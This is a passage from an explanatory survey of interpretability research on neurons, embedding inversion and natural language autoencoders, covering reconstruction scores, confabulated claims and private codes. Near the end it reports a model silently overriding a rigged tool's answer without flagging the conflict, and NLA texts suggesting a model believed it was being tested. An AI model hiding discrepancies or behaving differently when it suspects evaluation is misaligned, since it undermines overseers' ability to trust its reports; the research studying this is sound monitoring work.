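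Some of this structure exists in trained models. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser condition, that a broad concept should be more similar to the concepts below it than to those on other branches. In CLIP's image vectors, an average of 3% of the concepts on other branches broke this rule, compared with 33% when the researchers shuffled the hierarchy. The vectors for the concepts' names also followed the rule fairly well, but only after training.

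The paper's explanation is that people caption a photograph of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of many kinds of dog. If that is right, the geometry partly reflects how people use names.

### Neurons as the units

Everyone who studies a given model finds the same neurons. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers turned to learned dictionaries. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

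Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. He says many apparent mixtures grew out of a single concept during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Because the last phrase doesn't contain "iy", a name for that neuron would have to include some of this history to make sense.

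Neurons don't provide a universal list either. Each model has a fixed set, but the sets can differ between models trained on the same data. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for cars while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed tests on another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest, though some had unrelated functions. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two similar passages.

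Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on these seemingly unrelated inputs didn't mention John, even though that one word describes the neuron's effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

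In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects overlapping storage in the vectors that a language model passes from layer to layer, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons that compute between layers. If she is right, people could name neurons one by one but would still need learned directions or groups to describe those vectors.

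Even with perfect names, a description made of neurons could be very long. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neurons in the parts of the model active for each word, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But that left 320 neurons per layer for every word, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

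## Can a text be trained to carry the position of a vector?

The naming methods so far break a vector into parts, such as neurons or features, and can produce hundreds of names for a single word. Another approach trains one model to describe the whole vector in a short text and a second model to rebuild the vector from that text. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text carries most of the information about the original's position.

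### Recovering a text from its embedding

The original text is a perfect label for its embedding, because running it through the embedding model again gives the same vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether a program could recover that text from the vector alone. They were concerned about privacy, since companies often send embeddings of private documents to outside search services.

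Their method, Vec2Text, starts with one model's guess at the text. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector, and a second model, which sees both vectors and the difference between them, corrects the text. The last two steps repeat up to 50 times. A wider search also keeps several candidate texts at each step. For texts of 32 tokens, the results were:

| Stage | Cosine with the target vector | Texts recovered exactly |
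|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.91 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0.96 | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 0.99 | 40% |
| 50 corrections | 0.99 | 41% |
| 50 corrections, wider search | 0.99 | 92% |

With another embedding model and texts of about 81 tokens, Vec2Text recovered only 8% of the texts exactly, but the average cosine similarity was again 0.99. A text that differs from the original can therefore specify nearly the same position. Recovering the exact wording seems to depend on very fine details of the position. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors, a score for matching phrases fell by 87%, while search quality fell by only 2%. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies the same method to commercial embedding models.

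But a copy of the text isn't much of a description, and some vectors have no original text to recover. For example, the point halfway between two films in an embedding space may not correspond to any film. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to describe such points. They first had another model write summaries, reviews and comparisons of films from their titles. They then trained their own model to produce the same texts when given each film's vector in place of its title, adding a small network to convert the vectors into a form the model could read.

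To check a description, Tennenholtz and colleagues embedded it and compared the result with the original vector. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across 24 tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the similarity for a description of the wrong film. On the task of listing what two films had in common, the similarity was 0.86, but human raters gave the texts only 0.37 out of 1 for consistency with the plots. *ctELM* (2026) extended the approach to summaries of clinical trials and found that moving a vector in a medically meaningful direction changed the generated summary accordingly.

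### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can train a model to describe films using existing texts about those films, but no one has a set of correct descriptions of a language model's activations. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead scores a description by how well the original activation can be rebuilt from it.

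The system consists of two models, both of which begin as copies of the language model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with a placeholder for the vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's usual input vector. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs without seeing the passage that produced the activation.

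The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through. A learned affine map then turns its own activation at the end of the text into a guess at the original. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the text that the verbalizer writes for it and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so the text has to specify only its direction.

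An untrained copy of a language model responds with nonsense when given one of the model's later activations as an input word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of each passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

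After that, the summaries are no longer needed. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and the text's reward is minus the squared error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts with above-average rewards and less likely to write the others.
4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the new texts.

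The reconstructor can be trained directly with the gradient of the reconstruction error. That gradient can't pass back through the verbalizer's output, which is a series of separate word choices, so the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the loss requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, training also applies a penalty for moving away from the warm-started verbalizer:

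penalty = β × average of log(P(z | h) / P₀(z | h)),

where P is the probability that the current verbalizer writes the text, P₀ is the probability that the warm-started version would have written it, and β sets the penalty's strength. Statisticians call the average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A garbled text is expensive because the warm-started version would almost never have written it.

The verbalizer could also do well by copying the original passage. It sometimes quotes parts of the passage, but training passages were often too long to copy in full because its texts were limited to about 500 tokens.

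The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the fully trained NLAs in the paper. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Later gains are slow because FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Fraser-Taliente's page for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, one of the NLAs the team released, lists a score of 0.752 on the kind of text used to train it.

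These scores could still come from a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that the reconstructor can use but a reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the recoverable information about position seems to lie in the words' ordinary meanings. These tests don't show whether the texts are true, and many of their specific claims are false.

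### What the scores mean as distances

FVE compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean. For labelling, it is more useful to compare it with the distance between two activations. Let V be the average squared distance from an activation to the mean. The average squared distance between two activations picked at random is 2V, because each contributes its own V. The average squared error is (1 − FVE) × V, so

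typical error / typical distance = √((1 − FVE) / 2),

where "typical" means the root mean square.

| FVE | Typical error, as a share of the typical distance between two activations |
|---|---|
| 0 (guessing the mean) | 71% |
| 0.35 (after the warm start) | 57% |
| 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.98 | 10% |

At an FVE of 0.7, the text therefore cuts the error from 71% to 39% of a typical distance. That is enough to place an activation in the right part of the space, but perhaps not to distinguish it from its closest neighbours.

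Suppose two random activations are typically 10 apart, and a reconstruction is 3.9 from the original. It must then be closer to the original than to any activation more than 7.8 from the original. For a nearer activation, the result depends on the direction of the error. The reconstruction is closer to that neighbour only if the error moves it more than halfway there, measured along the line between the original and the neighbour. If the original is at (0, 0) and the neighbour is at (3, 0), a reconstruction at (1, 3.75) is closer to the original, but one at (2, 3.3) is closer to the neighbour.

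In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error would almost never do that, because nearly all of it would point in other directions. But an NLA's errors aren't random. If a text leaves out whatever distinguishes two activations, both get the same reconstruction, and that reconstruction can't be closest to both.

The length of the text also limits its precision. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, and reached an FVE of 0.70 with texts of at most 150 tokens. If the activations varied equally and independently in every dimension, following a normal distribution, any code would need at least

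(3,584 / 2) × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.70)) ≈ 3,100 bits

to reach that score. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 150-token text can hold at most about 2,600 bits, and readable English holds far less because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. The result is possible only because real activations are more regular than this, with much of their variation in fewer dimensions or in recurring patterns. Even so, greater precision is expensive. Under the same assumption, reducing the typical error from 39% to 10% of a typical distance would take more than three times as many bits.

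Squared error also doesn't reward some useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that a reconstructor's best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still zero. If the guess must have length 1, its expected squared error is 2 with or without the word, so squared error doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it.

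Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is at (0.6, 0.6), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the word "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the original. This method suits text because a description usually fits a whole set of points. On three models, Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful for answering questions as those of ordinary NLAs and contained fewer unsupported claims.

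### Finding the original among other activations

*Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes an independently developed version of the same idea for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm start taught the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and to predict nearby words. Reinforcement learning then rewarded texts of up to 128 tokens for the cosine similarity between the original activation and the one rebuilt from the text, again with a penalty to keep the text coherent. A retrieval test shows how often neighbouring activations are confused.

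Chalnev took 1,000 activations, wrote a text for each and rebuilt the activation from the text. Of the 1,000, the original was the closest to the rebuilt activation in 95.7% of cases and among the five closest in 99.1%. A random guess would pick the original 0.1% of the time.

This happened even though the average cosine between original and rebuilt activations was only about 0.8. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The FVE would be 0.6 if the mean of the activations were zero, but 0.2 if the squared length of the mean were 0.5, so the cosine alone isn't enough to compare this version with Anthropic's.

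Chalnev regards the retrieval result mainly as a check that the training works. The result calls for caution partly because 1,000 points are very sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so most of the wrong answers were probably far from the right one. Activations from sentences that differ in a single word would be a harder test. *Exploring generalization in NLA's* reports a less impressive result for a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. When the experimenter used it on other layers without retraining, the rebuilt activation ranked among the top 10 of 500 at least 40% of the time for layers 10 to 25, compared with 2% by chance.

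Lek and colleagues tested closely related texts, but they measured what a reader could learn from the descriptions instead of which vector was closest. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge model answered such questions using the description of either the right passage or the closely related one. After the warm start, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. A few hundred updates of reinforcement learning raised this to between three and eleven times, so training on reconstruction adds details that distinguish closely related texts.

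A text can identify an activation and still omit much of what it contains. Chalnev compared the texts with linear classifiers trained directly on the activations. A language model read each text and answered the same yes-or-no questions:

| Question about the passage | Classifier on the activation | Answer from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
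| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last score rose to 78.5% after Chalnev included other languages in the training text. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the texts gave the right first digit 52% of the time, while a classifier could read it from the activation every time. A classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows what they want to ask about an activation, and the text is more useful for finding out what to ask.

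### Which words carry the position?

Most NLA texts for Gemma-3-12B have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the nearby text with an explanation, and a comment on the final token, where the activation came from. *Some observations about NLA explanations* tested the parts by deleting them before reconstruction. Deleting the first two together made little difference to the reconstruction error, but deleting the comment on the final token greatly increased it.

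The training experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* point the same way. They changed only the texts used for the warm start:

| Warm-start texts | FVE after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 |
| Only the last paragraph of each summary | 0.67 |

Even when Claude was told to write false statements, it almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, which may be why the second score is so high. The experimenters also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up space.

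Much of the remaining text doesn't help reconstruction either. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* subtracted a small amount from the reward for every token. In Qwen3-8B, this made the texts about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015. It isn't clear how much of the reduction in length came from tighter wording and how much from omitting content. At the highest penalty, the verbalizer usually just repeated the last few words of the passage or the final token, and FVE fell below the level it had reached after the warm start. The final words are therefore important but can't account for the whole score.

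Full words are also easier to reconstruct than punctuation and spaces. A model that has just read "rhythmic" is probably representing something about rhythm, but a space could follow almost anything. An average FVE can therefore hide large differences between activations. Readers learn least from the easy cases, because they can already see the word.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

If a text carries a vector's position, editing the text should produce a useful new position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA text mentioned rabbits repeatedly.

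The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout this text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

They then added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the change. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself. From that strength upwards, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

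Using the difference makes the test easier, because any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out. If both are wrong by the same vector e, then (a + e) − (b + e) = a − b. The experiment therefore shows that the edit moves the reconstruction in a useful direction, but not that either reconstruction is accurate enough to use on its own. A stricter test replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found that the model plans the rhyme. The layer may therefore matter as much as the quality of the text.

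Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and adding the resulting direction made odd numbers much more common, and the effect was larger than that of a random direction. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it must have changed something the model uses to choose one.

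### Vectors for phrases

An NLA describes everything it can about an activation, but sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether the activation contains a particular concept, such as "black hole". Existing methods called lenses give each vocabulary token a direction at a given layer and list the tokens whose directions best match the activation. They may list "black" without "hole". Adding the two tokens' vectors doesn't give a distinct direction for the phrase, because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum.

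Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, compute a vector for the phrase from the language model's own activations. They insert the phrase into a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to keep the concept in mind, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. As the model processes the statement about Paris, its activations still contain traces of the concept. They subtract the usual activation at each position and take a weighted average of what remains.

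A check of the result used 500 single-token words, each of which already had a direction, and split them in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". In five models, the vector derived from the pieces was closest to the direction of the correct whole word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% for the average of the two pieces' vectors. The same method also gives vectors for phrases that have no direction of their own, but this test can't show how accurate those vectors are.

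The full method, Concept Lens, also has to find the phrase. It takes the tokens that a lens lists for an activation, has the model complete them into phrases using the original prompt as context, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation. Gong and colleagues tested it on 2,400 incomplete sentences that the model could finish only by working out an unstated concept. For example, the model has to work out "black hole" to name the event horizon as the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The right concept was among the top ten in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6% of the sentences with one lens and 54.5% with another. A method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%.

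When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the sentences, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was missing from the candidates, rather than because it had a bad vector.

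## Is a text that recovers the vector also true?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) earns its reward when the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's text. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction can't show that the text is a correct description. Their argument has four steps:

1. The score compares the original vector with the rebuilt one. It never checks a claim in the text against the facts.
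2. To rebuild a vector, the reconstructor only needs a text that singles that vector out from others.
3. A false sentence can single out a vector.
4. A high score therefore doesn't show that the text is true of the vector.

The third step is familiar from ordinary speech. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini." Everyone knows which man the speaker means, even if the man is drinking water.

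The first step works like the librarian's swap of "car" and "cat". If a verbalizer swapped "forest" and "market" in every text and its reconstructor undid the swap, the reconstruction error would be the same. Only the warm start on ordinary summaries and the penalty for moving away from it favour the correct words.

Šekrst and Geld worry most about claims of purpose. Suppose a text says that a state occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the vector, in which case deleting the claim about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words shift the rebuilt vector.

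They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A wrong account of the Texas feature would probably have failed this test.

The argument establishes that truth and reconstruction can come apart, but only experiments can show how often they do.

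### Paraphrases and translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing NLA texts, reordering their points or translating them into French lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly. This loss would grow during training if the two models were gradually developing a code, but it did not.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, made harsher changes to the texts of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score was

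(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the right one, and c₀ is the average similarity with wrong ones. The original texts scored 0.84.

| Change to the text | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

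The text still recovers the vector when synonyms replace its words, so the reconstructor relies mostly on their ordinary meaning rather than the exact wording. But a good paraphrase of a false sentence is also false. If a reconstructor has learned to treat mentions of markets as a sign of forests, it may treat "bazaar" the same way.

One result suggests that some false content helps recover the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model make the texts more coherent, partly by removing claims that contradicted each other, FVE fell substantially. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the rewriting may have removed useful false claims. It could also have removed true details, which would lower FVE too.

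### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract verifiable claims from Claude Opus 4.6's NLA texts and compare them with the original passages. Invented details, which researchers call confabulations, were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. The researchers also produced texts for each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the texts for recurring themes.

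Lek and colleagues found a worse trend in NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. Under the standard training method, unsupported details increased as the texts became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. The two teams used different models and tests, which may explain why their trends differed. Neither found that better reconstruction made the texts more truthful.

A false detail can improve the score. Suppose an activation is at (3, 1), where the first coordinate measures how strongly the passage concerns Korean court history. The reconstructor turns "a work of history" into (1, 0), with a squared error of 5. Adding a false reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* moves the reconstruction to (3, 0) and cuts the error to 1. The true phrase "a work of Korean court history" might also give (3, 0), and then both texts would score the same.

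Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take the results as evidence that the score measures closeness, since a measure of truth would treat related and unrelated falsehoods alike. Their reading fits the example above. But if true claims are closer on average, the score is still weakly correlated with truth across many claims, even though it is a poor guide to whether any one claim is true.

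Many confabulations probably occur because the activation doesn't contain the detail. In Dingeto's study, simple classifiers trained on single activations recovered the general subject of a passage with about 18% accuracy but specific facts with only about 6%, on a scale where 0 is chance. The verbalizer has learned to write specific descriptions, so it may add plausible guesses where details are missing. Choosing the most truthful of five texts reduced the share of false claims only slightly, from about 75% in a randomly chosen text to 69%.

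### Changing one claim at a time

The retrieval test in the previous section checked whether a text's reconstruction was closest to the right activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that someone monitoring a model already has the activation and instead needs to know which of several accounts of it is true. NLA training never compares rival accounts, so it doesn't directly reward texts for ruling out false ones.

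Denamganaï tested both tasks on a released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to choose between texts. The first test compared the verbalizer's text for each of 40 conversations with eight texts written for other conversations. The reconstructor picked the right text in all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the right text with a copy in which one claim was changed to something absent from the conversation. The reconstructor picked the original only 60.2% of the time (n = 35), compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error is 6.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

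The second result may be too pessimistic. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original text was true, although such texts often contain false claims. If an edit replaced one false claim with another, neither version was correct, which would push the result towards 50%. But the test was also easier for the judge than it would be for a human reader, because the judge could compare each account with the real activation, which a human can't interpret.

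Dingeto's larger audit supports the same conclusion. A language model changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative without changing the rest of the text. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05. Only 2.1% of the claims met this threshold. This is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be under 10%.

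The audit also depends on edits that change only the intended claim. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims seem grounded. The editor in the final audit changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

### An independent reconstructor

To study false claims that do affect the score, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from a template, so that every fact was known. Each story gave a name, a place and an object, followed later by an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the object but before the activity, so it could not contain the last two facts. One verbalizer's text had a reconstruction score of 0.94 despite four errors:

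| Part of the story | Fact | Verbalizer's word | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The word with the largest effect was "paint", which described an event that hadn't happened yet, and the only correct word had little effect. "Paint" must have given the reconstructor information other than its ordinary meaning. Dingeto calls such words private codes and found them in all five runs of the standard training method.

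We can test for a private code by giving the same text to a second reconstructor that has never been trained on this verbalizer's output. With the second reconstructor, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the story that carried codes, while true claims kept their effect. We would expect this if the true claims worked through meanings that both reconstructors had learned, and the false ones through a code shared only by the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

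These codes developed under unusually favourable conditions, with a fixed template and only 8 to 20 possible words for each blank. They don't seem to explain the scores of released NLAs. The paraphrase results suggest this, as does a test in which Denamganaï had a separate model reword an NLA's texts. The rewording moved the reconstructions only 2.1% as far as switching to another activation's text did.

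An independent reconstructor also can't show that a text is true. It would probably respond to the false reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* much as the original one does, because the reference suggests Korean history to any reader who knows the book. Swapping reconstructors catches private meanings, but the text must still be checked against the facts to catch false claims with ordinary meanings.

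### Training the model being described

Dingeto's proposed solution changes the model that produces the activations. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers that try to read chosen facts from the activations while the model is training. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets the importance of keeping the facts readable. Most methods in this field fit words to existing vectors, whereas RECAP changes the vectors so that they fit a chosen set of words.

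In the template stories, new NLAs trained on the modified models almost always gave the correct name, place and object, and the private codes disappeared. The modification raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001. Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small general language model, with 64 chosen words. The classifiers learned to detect whether each word had occurred in the recent text. The loss rose by about 0.01, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

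To check claims about these words, Dingeto trained new classifiers that had played no part in modifying the model. The last two rows of the table give the probability that such a classifier rates a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Ordinary Pythia-160M | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the NLA text that really occurred in the passage | 6% | 44% |
| Telling true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
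| The same, when an attacker picks the false word that best preserves the reconstruction score | 0.51 | 0.95 |

A random false word lowers the reconstruction score, but the attacker could avoid about 87% of that loss. Anyone relying on the score would therefore miss most of these falsehoods. The classifier still detected them because its input was the activation, not the edited text.

The NLA was still wrong about more than half of the words it mentioned, so the classifier is more reliable. But the classifier works well only for words someone chose in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for other words. Most of RECAP's benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra loss. A fact can also be readable from an activation without influencing the model, as in one test where changing the activation hardly affected behaviour.

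### Rewarding true claims

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for telling the truth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with an NLA for Qwen3-8B. After 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained for another 50 with the reward

reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4,

where s is a score from 1 to 9 from a language model acting as judge. The judge compared the text with the original passage and with four continuations that the model might have written. The multiplier made the judge responsible for about half of the variation in reward.

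This short phase made claims about the passage substantially more accurate. The only meaningful loss the researchers found was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts they had added to the activations.

In an earlier experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. This made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the texts vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA produced a text with false connections to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version trained with the penalty described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university.

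Vagueness is a safe way to be right, and Denamganaï's measure of informativeness shows what it costs. If a claim c is true of a share μ(c) of all activations, its informativeness is

I(c) = −log₂ μ(c).

A claim that is true of every activation, such as "the model is processing text", provides 0 bits of information. A claim true of half of them provides 1 bit, and a claim true of one in a thousand provides about 10. Rewarding only truth would therefore favour uninformative texts, although a reward based on reconstruction alone tolerates false ones. In the 50-round phase, the researchers told the judge to give almost no credit for vague statements, and the texts became only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale.

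Even without the extra reward, NLA texts can contain true information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA texts about its activations than when it read the document itself. The same text can therefore contain both inventions and valuable correct information.

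Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the texts became worse at indicating a book's historical period and at mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaced these facts with details that helped reconstruction more, because the facts contribute little to the vector's position.

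A text can help recover the vector by copying the passage. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage, instead of a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for full NLAs, although the models differ. An exact quotation is true and helps recover the vector, but the reader could already see those words.

### Claims about the model's own processing

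Nearly all of these tests check claims about the passage. People who use NLAs to investigate a model often want to know about its inner state, such as whether it suspects it is being tested or intends to deceive. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's training neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them.

Independent evidence has supported some claims of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA texts indicated that it was relying on an answer it had already worked out, and a separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this account. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA texts repeatedly described the user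 as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to find faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The evidence is harder to interpret when a text attributes a belief to the model. NLA texts sometimes described Opus 4.6 as believing it was being tested when its output gave no sign of this. Such texts were more common in tests than in ordinary use and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But that state might represent artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark, and the experiments don't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

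Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat NLA texts as hypotheses and test them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that there may be no other way to test claims about hidden goals or strategic deception. They propose a partial check based on the rhyme experiment in the previous section. An investigator edits the text's claim about what a state does, then rebuilds the activation from both the original and the edited text. If the two vectors are the same, the reconstruction score gives no support to the claim. If they differ, the investigator can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also recommend reporting these claims separately from words that only identify the activation, and reporting the NLA's error rate on claims that can be checked.

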